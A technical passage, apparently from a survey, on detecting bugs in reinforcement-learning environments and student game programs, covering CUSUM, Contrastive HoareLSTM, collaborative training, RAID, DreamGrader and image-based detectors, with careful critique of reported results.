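When bugs are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last 10% of bugs. With 5% of environments buggy, perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 49% to 51%. Retesting flagged environments with new episodes removes false alarms caused by chance. Retesting doesn't help if the model consistently mispredicts something that correct environments do, because a second test with the same model will repeat the mistake.

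When most environments are buggy, the opposite problem arises and passes become less reliable. In one of Nie and colleagues' samples of Bounce programs, 84.6% were broken, so almost every flag was correct. But their figures imply that about 42% of the programs that passed were also broken.

### Accumulating small differences

A bug may change every step slightly without pushing any of them above δ. Sequential tests can detect such bugs by adding up evidence as the episode proceeds. A common one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. At step t it updates a running total:

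Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction error exceeds its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total Sₜ tends to fall towards zero while errors are normal and to climb if they stay high. The test raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h.

A higher h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. Suppose k = 0.5, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and a bug raises their average by one standard deviation. With h = 4, CUSUM detects the bug after about 8 steps but gives a false alarm about every 340 steps in a correct environment. With h = 8, detection takes about 16 steps and false alarms come about 19,000 steps apart. A threshold on single steps with the same false-alarm rate as h = 8 would take about 500 steps to detect this bug. CUSUM is less suited to a bug that appears only once.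 With h = 8, a single error of 5 standard deviations adds only 4.5 to the total, and the following normal steps soon cancel it.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used k = 0.5 and h = 8 to monitor the world model of a simulated walking robot. After Yang doubled gravity, the alarm came within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no earlier false alarm. The model was still learning, so its normal error kept changing, and Yang compared each new error with a moving window of recent ones. A moving window is unsuitable for bug testing because a test environment may be faulty from the first step, and the window would treat errors caused by the fault as normal. The normal average and standard deviation should come from the reference instead.

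CUSUM did poorly in *OOD-RL-Bench*, with an average AUC of 49.5%, no better than guessing. Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well on a fault that grew gradually, but other detectors did better there too. CUSUM's scores also tended to rise late in correct episodes, so a high total was not good evidence of a fault. A tester can allow for this by calibrating h on whole reference episodes, using the largest Sₜ as each episode's score. This controls false alarms but doesn't make the test more sensitive.

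If the tester has a specific bug in mind, likelihoods are more informative than prediction errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) describes a version of CUSUM for dependent steps that sums the log of the ratio of each transition's probability under the changed environment to its probability under the original. For the piece that should move by +1 or −1 at random but always moves by +1, each +1 doubles the cumulative ratio, and a single −1 would reduce it to zero.

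In a correct environment, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/q is at most q, even if the tester checks it after every step. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the tester can stop and report a bug as soon as the ratio reaches 20. In the example this happens after five moves of +1, when the ratio is 32, and the reference starts with five such moves only about 3% of the time. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a test of this kind to judge agents' trajectories while they are still running. However, the tester has to specify the bug or learn a model of it. The test in the example would never flag a piece that always moved by −1.

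*DARLING* (2026) monitors rewards and transitions separately for each state and action, so a tester could see where a bug is and whether it affects the reward or the transition. Using so many detectors also makes a false alarm more likely. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so it would need at least 3,000 detectors for rewards alone, each with a very low false-alarm rate.

### When the test finds nothing

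A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that two environments are equivalent. A bug may be too small for the threshold, or the agent may not have reached it. Suppose a bug appears in 3% of episodes and the detector always catches it. The chance that 100 episodes are all clean is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 100 clean episodes, the tester can rule out, at roughly 95% confidence, only bugs that this agent would meet in at least 3% of episodes. A bug that this agent rarely meets might appear in every episode with a different agent.

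Raising the threshold makes a clean result easier to get and less informative. Formal equivalence tests avoid this by requiring evidence that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. A simpler check is to plant bugs of known size and see which the detector finds. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM's AUC was 92.7% for a fault that enlarged each change of state by 120%, but only 60.8% for one that enlarged each change by 15%. A clean result from that detector would be weak evidence against a 15% error in the physics, no matter how many correct episodes the detector had passed.

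## Comparing with both correct and broken examples

With a single learned model, the tester has to set the threshold above the model's own error, which hides small bugs. Nie and colleagues propose Contrastive HoareLSTM for testers who have a broken program as well as a correct one. They train a model on each program and check which model better predicts the program under test.

### Subtracting the prediction errors

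Write M⁺ for the correct program and M⁻ for the broken one. One HoareLSTM learns from recordings of M⁺ and predicts a reward R̂⁺ and a next state T̂⁺ at each step. Another network of the same design learns from M⁻ and predicts R̂⁻ and T̂⁻. When the test environment M′ returns a reward R′ and a next state T′, the detector computes

d̂(s, a) = α ( |R′ − R̂⁺| − |R′ − R̂⁻| ) + β ( ‖T′ − T̂⁺‖ − ‖T′ − T̂⁻‖ )

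A positive result means the broken-program model predicted better, which is evidence of a bug. A negative result favours the correct program.

Take the five-cell corridor, with bug A (the agent gets stuck in cell 3) as the broken example. Let α = β = 1, and suppose both models overestimate the next cell by 0.1 and predict the rewards exactly. The agent moves right twice, starting in cell 2:

| Move | Correct-program model predicts | Broken-program model predicts | d̂ if M′ has bug A | d̂ if M′ is correct |
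|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

The average is +0.5 for the buggy program and −0.4 for the correct one, so a threshold of zero separates them. A plain HoareLSTM would give 0.6 and 0.1, and the tester would have to know the model's error to choose a threshold between them.

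### When the errors cancel

Nie and colleagues argue that if the two models are of the same type and similar size, their approximation errors "could cancel out". They did in the example, because both models were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A realistic case is a random event, such as a ball launch in Bounce. If both models predict the same average launch, their errors are equal and the launch adds nothing to d̂, whereas a plain HoareLSTM would count it as a difference even in a correct program.

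Unequal errors do not cancel. Suppose the correct-program model overestimates by 0.05 and the broken-program model by 0.15, perhaps because it had less training data. Every ordinary step contributes −0.1. If an episode has 20 ordinary steps and bug A occurs once, the total is −2.0 + 0.9 = −1.1, and the buggy program passes. If the two errors were swapped, each ordinary step would contribute +0.1, and a correct program could fail. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the distance depends on how well each model is trained. To be safe, the tester has to measure d̂ on the correct program and adjust the threshold, much as with a single model.

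Image researchers have used the same kind of subtraction. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes a model trained on pictures of clothing that gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits, largely because of their empty backgrounds. Comparing its probabilities with those of a second model, trained on distorted copies of the same pictures, raised the AUC from 9.1% to 99.6%. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) point out that both models must capture the background equally well. They replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor, which needs no training. Unlike a model of one broken program, neither method requires a guess about what the anomalies will look like.

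The evidence that subtraction helps HoareLSTM is mixed. Car-Easy has only one kind of bug, so the broken example contains the same kind the detector has to find. With the car driving straight, the contrastive version classified 100% of states correctly and the plain version 99.3%. With random driving, the contrastive version classified 94.5% of states correctly and found 86.0% of the bug states, against 98.5% and 94.1% for the plain version. In Car-Hard with random driving, the contrastive version found more of the bug states (87.1% against 80.0%) and more of its flags were correct (93.9% against 76.5%), but the plain version's overall accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

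### Bugs that fit neither model

Subtraction can also cancel the evidence of a bug. By the triangle inequality, the contrastive distance on any step satisfies

|d̂(s, a)| ≤ α |R̂⁺ − R̂⁻| + β ‖T̂⁺ − T̂⁻‖

The right-hand side depends only on the two predictions, not on what the test environment returns. If both models predict the same thing, d̂ is zero even when the environment returns something very different. For example, bug B gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 at the end of the corridor. If both models predict 1, both are wrong by 0.5, but d̂ is zero and misses the bug, whereas the distance from a plain HoareLSTM would be 0.5.

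The detector can even count a bug as evidence that a program is correct, because a program that resembles neither example may still be closer to the correct one. Suppose a new bug moves the agent from cell 3 straight to cell 5 without a reward. If both models are perfect, the correct-program model predicts cell 4, which is off by 1, and the broken-program model predicts cell 3, which is off by 2, so d̂ = −1.

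*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) measured a similar effect. It compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one class of anomaly, at the same target false-alarm rate. In data on misuse of mobile-phone frequencies, adding one class raised recall on that class and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but recall on two dissimilar classes fell by more than 50%.

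The harm was greatest when the known anomaly looked much like normal data. When Ye and colleagues used an obvious anomaly, recall on dissimilar classes hardly changed. Using two known anomalies improved detection of most other classes but worsened it for one. These detectors learn a single anomaly score instead of subtracting two predictions, so the results don't transfer directly to Contrastive HoareLSTM, but they suggest that testers should be wary of relying on a few subtle bugs as examples.

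*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a paper on anomalies in graphs, argues that a detector trained on one class of anomaly can recognise an unseen class only as a departure from normality. For a bug tester, that departure is the plain HoareLSTM distance, which requires no extra computation because the contrastive method already computes the correct-program model's error. In the example of the jump to cell 5, the errors of 1 and 2 are both far above normal, so the tester could report an unknown bug. But this requires a threshold for the plain distance, and the contrastive method was meant to make that threshold less important.

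The agent in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) can reject all of its existing models. It acts in an environment whose rules change without warning, and it keeps a library of learned transition and reward models. It compares how probable the recent data is under each model, and adds a new model when it encounters a new kind of environment. Contrastive HoareLSTM has a fixed pair of models and always favours one of them, unless they tie.

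### The Bounce experiment

Nie and colleagues tested the contrastive method on Bounce in 2021. In a correct program, the ball bounces off the walls and the paddle. When it enters the goal or hits the floor, it disappears, the player or the opponent scores a point, and a new ball appears. Pupils build the game by dragging commands, such as "score point", under fixed conditions, such as "when run". The 711,274 submissions came from 453,211 pupils and contain 111,773 different programs.

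The labels come from the list of legal and illegal commands, so they depend on the code, while the detector's only input is gameplay. Nie and colleagues chose Bounce partly because such a list was easy to write, and they say this way of labelling will not scale to other assignments.

They trained on one correct program and ten broken ones. They wrote the broken programs by guessing which bugs would be most common, without looking at any pupil's work. The documentation for their code names eight of them. In one the ball passes through the wall, in another it bounces off the goal, and in another it doesn't bounce off the paddle. Others launch several balls, award no point for a goal, or don't launch a new ball after a miss, and one program is empty.

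The test agent had learned to win the game. Each of the ten broken programs gave one contrastive distance, and a majority vote of the ten decided whether a test program was broken. Nie and colleagues divided the programs into a common group, each submitted by more than ten pupils, and a rare group. The common group accounts for about 80% of submissions but only 3,190 different programs, while the rare group has 108,583. From each group they drew 250 correct and 250 broken programs. They also tested a classifier that reads the code as text. The counts below follow from their percentages:

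| Programs and method | Correct programs passed, of 250 | Broken programs caught, of 250 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, Contrastive HoareLSTM | 249 | 218 | 93.4% |
| Common, code as text | 148 | 223 | 74.2% |
| Rare, Contrastive HoareLSTM | 244 | 226 | 94.0% |
| Rare, code as text | 110 | 232 | 68.4% |

The text classifier caught slightly more broken programs in both groups. Playing the game did better overall because it marked only 7 of the 500 correct programs as broken, whereas the text classifier marked 242. In a classroom, a pupil whose working game was marked as broken would be told to look for a bug that isn't there.

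With 500 programs per group, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the 0.6-point difference between common and rare programs could be due to chance. The experiment also lacks a plain HoareLSTM for comparison, so it shows that the whole system works on these programs, but not that subtracting the second error improves it.

The majority vote is puzzling. Suppose a program's only bug is that the ball bounces off the goal. The model trained on that bug should predict the program well, but most of the other nine broken-program models learned from programs in which the goal works. Those models should predict much the same thing as the correct-program model, so their votes would depend on small differences in model error. *Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (Liu, Stephan and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include all three from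 the original paper, describes a different rule for the same system, in which a program counts as broken if the distance is high at any step. This rule suits examples with one bug each much better than a majority vote does.

### Accuracy on natural samples

Half of the programs in the main test were correct, but most of the different programs that pupils submitted were broken. In an appendix, Nie and colleagues also tested samples with the natural mix:

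| Programs | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "broken" | Broken programs caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 88.8% | 84.6% | 87.0% | 99.7% |
| Rare | 94.4% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 100% |

The detector beats always answering "broken" by only 4.2 percentage points on common programs and 1.6 on rare ones. If these samples also contained 500 programs each, as the percentages suggest, those margins amount to 21 and 8 programs.

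Accuracy alone makes the detector look worse than it is. Almost all the programs it flagged were broken, whereas always answering "broken" would fail every pupil who had written a working game. Its passes were much less reliable. About 44% of the rare programs it passed were broken, and the share was similar for common programs.

The appendix text gives slightly different accuracies for always answering "broken": 86.1% for common programs and 94.3% for rare ones. The 94.3% comes from 66,580 broken and 3,999 correct programs, while the main text's counts of 101,986 and 6,597 would give 93.9%. The figures in the table above are the fairer comparison because they describe the samples on which Nie and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy.

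Both kinds of sample count each distinct program once, even if thousands of pupils submitted it, so neither accuracy gives the share of pupils who would receive the right grade.

### Fewer broken examples

Nie and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller sets of broken examples. The table gives the accuracy, with an asterisk where the detector called every program broken:

| Broken examples | Common, balanced | Rare, balanced | Common, natural | Rare, natural |
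|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0%* | 50.0%* | 84.6%* | 92.8%* |
| 5 | 89.4% | 92.8% | 84.6%* | 92.8%* |
| 7 | 92.4% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 92.8%* |
| 10 | 93.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% | 94.4% |

In a blog post, Nie and colleagues say that five broken programs are enough for "a decent performance". The balanced tests support this, but on the natural samples five examples did no better than always answering "broken", and for rare programs even seven examples did no better than that.

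With three examples, the detector marked every correct program as broken. A tester would instead expect too few examples to make it miss unfamiliar bugs. The threshold may have been too low, or the broken-program models may have predicted ordinary play better than the correct-program model did.

The results with five examples are also hard to reconcile. On the balanced sample of common programs, the detector passed 249 of the 250 correct programs, but on the natural sample it flagged every program. It could hardly do both with the same threshold. With the error rates it had on the balanced sample, its accuracy on the natural sample would have been about 82%, lower than the 84.6% it got by flagging everything. Nie and colleagues may have chosen a separate threshold for each sample to maximise accuracy, in which case the reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

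The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. Nie and colleagues picked each smaller set by their "best guess" of which bugs were representative, and they note that some broken examples are probably more useful than others. Testing many random sets of each size would separate the number of examples from their quality.

### Unseen bugs and larger environments

The rare programs provide the best evidence about unseen bugs. The detector caught 226 of 250, even though the people who wrote its training examples had not looked at any of these programs. But pupils had only a small set of commands to combine. Liu and colleagues list 28 possible types of error, each pairing an event, such as the ball hitting the wall, with a wrong consequence, such as a point for the opponent. So a rare program may be a new combination of familiar errors.

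They also report that each of the ten training programs had a single error, so the examples covered at most ten of the 28 error types. Some test programs probably contained types missing from the examples. The detector may have flagged those programs because they also contained familiar errors, since detecting one error is enough to classify a program correctly as broken. When Liu and colleagues later extended the method to identify individual errors, its accuracy was only 75.5%.

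A more direct test would remove one type of bug from the training examples and measure how often the detector catches programs with only that type of bug. The dataset would allow this because it records which bugs each program has.

Bounce also makes the bugs easy to reach and see. Nie and colleagues note that most of them occur close to the goal, so an agent that plays to win will usually encounter them. The errors tend to be large because the ball either bounces or it doesn't. Their code keeps the pupils' speed settings in separate versions of the simulator, so in the basic version every correct program moves the ball at the same speed. Bounce therefore provides little evidence about bugs like Walker2D's slippery foot, where one number is slightly wrong, or about environments with many correct variants.

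Larger games have more varied bugs. *GBQA* (2026) contains 30 games with 124 verified bugs, and the best language model in its original tests, Claude Opus 4.6, found fewer than half of them, though newer models may do better. A tester would struggle to write broken examples of every kind of bug in these games. Newer graders of pupils' work can work without broken examples. In *Raven* (2026), which grades programs in the beginners' language Scratch, the teacher supplies grading criteria and a shared sequence of inputs, and a language model judges video of the running program.

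Old versions of research environments are a ready source of broken examples. A tester could train one model on the corrected Walker2D and another on the version with uneven feet, then check which better predicts a third copy of unknown origin. The contrastive distance suits this task because the tester knows which difference to look for. But if the copy had a different bug in a situation where both versions behave alike, the distance would stay near zero.

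## Steering the test agent towards bugs

A detector examines only the transitions that the test agent produces, so it can't find a bug the agent never reaches, however good the learned model is. If a share p of the agent's episodes reach a bug, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance therefore requires

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For a bug that 1% of episodes reach, that is 299 episodes. If the detector catches the bug only half of the times the agent reaches it, the number rises to 598. With a perfect detector, an agent that reached the same bug in half of its episodes would need only five, so a better agent can cut the number of test episodes by a factor of about 60.

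### What random, winning and curious agents miss

The simplest test agent chooses its actions at random. Nie and colleagues recommend this when every state is easy to reach, because the agent quickly produces varied trajectories. A random agent tends to miss bugs that appear only after a difficult stretch of play. If reaching a platform takes ten correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time, the agent gets there about once in a million attempts.

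*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) compared random agents with curiosity-driven ones, which earn rewards for novelty. The game map was 500 by 500 metres, with sequences of jumps, climbable walls and lifts. With 320 agents running in parallel, the curiosity-driven agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. The random agents reached only the easily accessible areas, even though both kinds could start new episodes from places that agents had already visited.

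The system measures novelty by the agent's position. It keeps a list of visited points and adds a new one when an agent is more than 5 metres from all of them. Each visit to a point gives a reward of 0.5 × (1 − N/500), where N is the number of visits so far, so the reward shrinks to zero at the 500th visit. The agents found a hole that the researchers had left in a wall. They also found a bug nobody had planted, a gap between two objects where the physics engine eventually threw the trapped agent into the sky. The system recorded both bugs because the agents crossed a boundary that the designers had drawn around the playable area.

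This kind of curiosity tends to miss bugs that don't lead anywhere new. The agent can miss a door that awards the wrong number of points, or a jump that fails only at full speed, because it gains nothing by trying unusual actions at a familiar spot. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that curiosity-driven learning may also break down in a buggy environment.

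An agent trained to win gets further into games where beginners fail early, but it won't trigger bugs that only a losing player would meet. For example, if a Bounce program gives the opponent no point when the player misses the ball, an agent that never misses won't expose the bug.

Winning agents also tend to repeat one route. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes a language-model agent that found four previously unknown bugs in an online role-playing game. One let the character pass through walls and floors into a void, and the agent found it partly by leaving the prescribed path. Wuji, an earlier test agent trained with reinforcement learning, missed one of the game's bugs because it always used the inventory menu.

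### The cold-start problem

The tester could instead reward the agent for exposing bugs, but this requires a detector that can already recognise them. If the detector learns from broken programs, it needs trajectories from an agent that already reaches the bugs. Nie and colleagues call this circular dependency the cold-start problem. It is less severe for a plain HoareLSTM, which needs no broken programs for training.

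Their solution is collaborative training, in which the agent and the detector take turns to learn:

1. Record trajectories with a random agent or one trained to win.
2. Train the detector on them and set the step threshold δ.
3. Train the agent in the broken environment, with a reward of 1 for every step whose distance exceeds δ and 0 for every other step. The game's own score no longer counts.
4. Record trajectories with the new agent and return to step 2.

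If the tester also records the new agent's steps in the reference, retraining the model on them should remove some false targets, which are steps that the model predicted badly but that contain no bug.

### Car-Hard by iteration

Nie and colleagues tested collaborative training on Car-Hard, the driving game with small buggy patches. The table gives percentage precision and recall for individual bug states, averaged over five runs. It leaves out the Gaussian mixture, whose recall never exceeded 3%.

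| Method | Random agent: precision | Random agent: recall | Round 1: precision | Round 1: recall | Round 2: precision | Round 2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoareLSTM | 76.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive HoareLSTM | 93.9 | 87.1 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 96.6 |
| Noisy supervised learning | 12.6 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 94.0 | 47.7 | 82.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 32.0 | 96.4 | 53.0 | 95.6 | 74.8 | 96.7 |

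After one round, the agent drove straight to the buggy patches, and HoareLSTM's recall rose from 80% to 100%. The 80% is an average. The detector may have missed 20% of the bug states in every run, or it may have found all of them in four runs and none in the fifth, perhaps because the random agent hardly met a bug in that run.

Part of the improvement comes from the agent rather than the detector. The autoencoder's precision rose from 32% to 53% in the first round, but its results imply that bug states also rose from about 17% to about 38% of all tested states. By the same rough calculation, the share of normal states it wrongly flagged rose from about 43% to 51%, so its precision improved only because the agent spent more time in buggy patches.

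A second round did not always help. The supervised classifier lost more than 11 points of recall and HoareLSTM lost a point of precision, while the other two methods in the table improved. Nie and colleagues leave the reasons to future work and say that their environments needed no more than one round. For Bounce, they used a fixed agent that had learned to win, so their evidence for collaborative training comes only from the driving game.

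### An agent that settles on one bug

Collaborative training rewards the agent for each step it spends on a bug, so staying on one bug for 80 steps earns 80, while visiting ten bugs for one step each earns 10. Finding one bug is enough to grade a program as broken, but a developer repairing an environment needs to find the others too.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, met this problem at the games company Electronic Arts. They wanted to find tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper too reliably in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26, so they trained agents to score against it. Twenty ordinary training runs with different random seeds produced only two tricks: a quick shot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

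Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for any trick that an earlier agent found. A goal counts as the same trick if the agent used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the earlier position. In ten rounds, RAID found both of the original tricks and eight more. The developers reviewed the results of the first RAID run and recognised six tricks that human testers had also found. Later rounds found fewer new tricks, and the last 11 rounds of a 30-round run added only three.

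A bug tester could similarly withhold the reward for differential states that earlier agents have found, but it would need a careful rule for what counts as the same bug. One NHL agent alternated between two shooting positions, so about a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle, and later agents were still rewarded for repeating them. Other agents scored without shooting, which the first version of the recording code did not account for.

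RAID also can't confirm a repair. Two runs on the same version of the game found partly different tricks, so a later run may miss a trick by chance even if it still works. Fuchs and colleagues advise testers to imitate the original trick after the repair. For an environment bug, the equivalent is to recreate the state and repeat the action that exposed the bug.

### DreamGrader

Liu and colleagues changed the agent's reward in DreamGrader, a system that identifies the errors in a student's program. It uses a rubric of eight possible errors, such as "when the ball hits the goal, no new ball is launched". Each training program has a label y that records which of these errors it contains. An exploring policy plays the program and produces a trajectory τ, from which a classifier g estimates the probability of each label.

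A good trajectory reveals as much as possible about the label. The mutual information between the two measures this:

I(τ; y) = H[y] − H[y | τ]

H[y] is the uncertainty about the label before anyone plays the program, and H[y | τ] is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the trajectory. Calculating the second term requires the true probability of each label given the trajectory, which nobody knows. Using the classifier's estimate instead gives a lower bound:

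I(τ; y) ≥ H[y] + E[log g(y | τ)]

The collection of programs determines the label entropy H[y], so training only has to raise the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This average rises when the classifier gets better at predicting labels from trajectories, or when the policy produces trajectories that are more informative about the label.

Rewarding the policy only at the end of an episode would not show which action was informative. Liu and colleagues therefore split the final log-probability into the changes at each step. If τₜ is the trajectory up to step t, the reward is

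rₜ = log g(y | τₜ₊₁) − log g(y | τₜ)

For example, 12% of the training programs contain the error "when the ball enters the goal, the player gets no point", and the classifier initially gives this error a probability of 0.12. If the program has the error, seeing a goal that scores no point might raise the probability to 0.95, which gives the policy a reward of log(0.95 / 0.12) ≈ 2.1. A second such goal adds almost no information, so its reward is close to zero. In a correct program, a goal that scores a point might raise the probability of "no error" from 0.88 to 0.99, so the policy also receives a reward of about 0.12 for ruling the error out.

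The rewards in an episode add up to the total change in log-probability, which here can't exceed log(1 / 0.12) ≈ 2.1. The agent therefore gets no extra reward for repeating a bug, unlike in collaborative training.

Exposing different errors requires different behaviour, such as hitting the goal or deliberately missing the ball. DreamGrader trains a separate exploring policy for each error type, with its own classifier, and runs each policy for one episode. The cold-start problem remains because an untrained classifier gives meaningless rewards, so the policies don't start learning until the system has recorded at least 500 episodes. By then, the classifier has learned from errors found by chance.

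DreamGrader identifies errors using labels instead of a reference environment or a model of correct transitions, so it can report only errors on the rubric.

### How DreamGrader compares

Liu and colleagues compared DreamGrader with human graders, two simpler versions of DreamGrader and an extension of Play to Grade. The extension trained one distance model and one policy for each of the eight error types, and reported an error if the distance given by that error type's model was high at any step. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All figures are averages over the eight error types.

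| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| DreamGrader | 94.3% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 84.6% |
| DreamGrader, one policy for all errors | 91.3% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| DreamGrader, reward only at the end | 84.8% | 36.3% | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| Play to Grade, extended | 75.5% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 26.1% |

DreamGrader's accuracy of 94.3% is close to the humans' 95.8%, but almost a quarter of the errors it reported were not in the program, compared with 5% for the humans. Its accuracy is high despite these false reports because most labels are "no error". The automated graders' results imply that only about one label in six was an error, so a grader that never reported any would be right roughly 84% of the time, more often than the extended Play to Grade. The human figure is uncertain, since it comes from nine volunteers who all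 graded the same six programs.

The comparison with Play to Grade is uneven because its extension learned from eight curated programs, each with a single error, while DreamGrader learned from 3,556 labelled ones. Liu and colleagues also ran the original code with little tuning. They explain that the older method was not designed for more programs and could not feasibly use thousands, because it trains a distance model and a policy for each one. The results therefore don't show which method would do better with the same few examples.

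The simplified versions of DreamGrader are a fairer test of its design because they used the same 3,556 programs. Giving the reward only at the end of an episode lowered F1 from 84.6% to 36.6%, so the large training set was not enough without the step-by-step reward. Using one policy for all errors lowered F1 from 84.6% to 70.8%.

Labelling 3,556 programs by hand would take about 178 hours at the volunteers' average of three minutes per program. A smaller set may be enough for some games. For Breakout, in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks, Liu and colleagues wrote 64 programs and trained DreamGrader on half of them. One error lets the ball get stuck on the paddle, but only if the paddle hits it from the side while it is falling. DreamGrader learned to trigger this error and correctly judged whether it was present in 30 of the 32 test programs. However, the same team wrote both the training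 and test programs, so they may be more alike than real students' programs.

DreamGrader did worse when programs varied in harmless ways. When Liu and colleagues varied the speeds of the ball and paddle in Bounce, accuracy fell to about 89% and precision to between 40% and 46%. The drop was about the same whether or not the training programs had included the tested speeds. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to fast balls, which the agent can't reliably hit into the goal.

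### Bugs that hide other bugs

One bug can stop the agent from reaching another. In the corridor, an agent stuck in cell 3 never reaches the faulty reward. In Bounce, if no ball appears at the start, the tester can't check what happens when a ball hits the paddle. Liu and colleagues label such errors as absent, so missing them doesn't lower a grader's accuracy. For real use, they suggest that the student fix the reported errors and resubmit the program until the grader finds no more. If the tester can choose the starting state, it is quicker to start some episodes beyond the blocking bug.

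One bug can also make the evidence for another ambiguous. Suppose a bug makes a Bounce program launch two balls, and one hits the wall at the same moment the other hits the floor. The opponent's score rises by one. The program may have correctly awarded the point for hitting the floor, or it may have two more bugs and award a point for hitting the wall but none for hitting the floor. The agent has to keep playing until the two events happen separately.

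DreamGrader most often misjudged errors in the opponent's score when there were several balls. The human graders could work out the cause, but they played up to 40 episodes per program, while DreamGrader had one episode for each error type. A learned reference model would not reliably identify the cause either, because a correct Bounce program has only one ball in play, so the model's training data would contain no examples with two.

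Play to Grade avoids most of this difficulty because its task is only to determine whether a program is broken, and the extra ball is enough to show that it is. A maintainer repairing a benchmark, however, needs to separate the bugs and should test again after each repair.

### Covering code and connections

Recent work on game testing does more than count positions. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) considers a switch that controls lights in several rooms. An agent that flips the switch can't see whether the lights behind closed doors respond. The paper's tool, cMarlTest, adds a second agent that only watches and shares what it sees with the first.

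They tested it on a maze game with buttons and doors. They measured how much area the agents explored, how many button and door states they observed, and how many connections between buttons and doors they exercised. The pair covered more than a single agent on all three measures. Coverage of connections matters because an agent could visit every room and still miss a bug such as a button that opens the wrong door.

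*CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau et al., 2026) points out that different actions in the same game state can run different parts of the program, so visiting every state doesn't guarantee that the agent has run all the code. The paper's agent receives the name of a function to trigger and, at each step, a list of the functions that its last action called. It learned from recordings of human testers playing the survival game Crafter and a robot game built with the Godot engine.

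| Measure | Crafter, without the list | Crafter, with the list | Robot game, without the list | Robot game, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that triggered the target function | 48.8% | 56.5% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Functions triggered at least once during testing | 93.0% | 96.9% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Recording the function calls slowed the games by no more than 8%. This approach would suit a maintainer who has changed a few functions and wants to test those first. But running a faulty function won't expose a bug that appears only for certain inputs. Adaikkappan and colleagues also measured coverage instead of bugs found.

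*GBQA* reports that its best agent, given the design documents and source code, found 25% of the 124 bugs when it could take 50 steps per game and 48% when it could take 500. Without the documents and code, it found 35% in 500 steps. The agent found most of its easy bugs within about 300 steps, but at 500 it was still finding more hard bugs, which show up only as contradictions between distant moments in a game.

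Testers can use several kinds of agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the exploring policy and the bug detector can be learned separately. A tester can run random, winning and curious agents in the test environment and apply one HoareLSTM to all their trajectories, with thresholds calibrated for each agent.

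## World models and image-based detectors

In Bounce, a detector can compare positions and velocities because each state is a short list of numbers. Many games and robots provide only images, and comparing those pixel by pixel works poorly for small objects. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a four-pixel ball in the wrong place changes only eight of 7,056 pixels, so slight errors in the predicted background can outweigh the difference. One remedy is to train a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, called an embedding or latent state, and compare those instead.

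### Distances between consecutive frames

Wilkins, Watkins and Stathis (2020), in *A Metric Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in Video Games*, used this idea a year before Play to Grade. Their State-State Siamese Network (S3N) turns each frame of a game into 64 or 256 numbers. It learns from recordings of the correct game, using three frames at a time: a frame sₜ, the next frame sₜ₊₁, and a frame sᵢ from some other moment. Training minimises

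max(0, d(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ, sᵢ) + 0.2)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the unrelated frame is at least 0.2 further away than the next frame. After training, consecutive frames of the correct game should lie close together, so the detector scores a new transition by the distance between its two frames. If a ball jumps across the screen, each frame may look normal by itself, but the distance between them will be large.

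Wilkins and colleagues tested S3N on seven Atari games, with about 200,000 frames per game. They added artificial bugs to about half the recordings. The table gives the range of AUC across the games.

| Artificial bug | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering | 99.97% | 100% |
| Image split horizontally | 96.7% | 99.5% |
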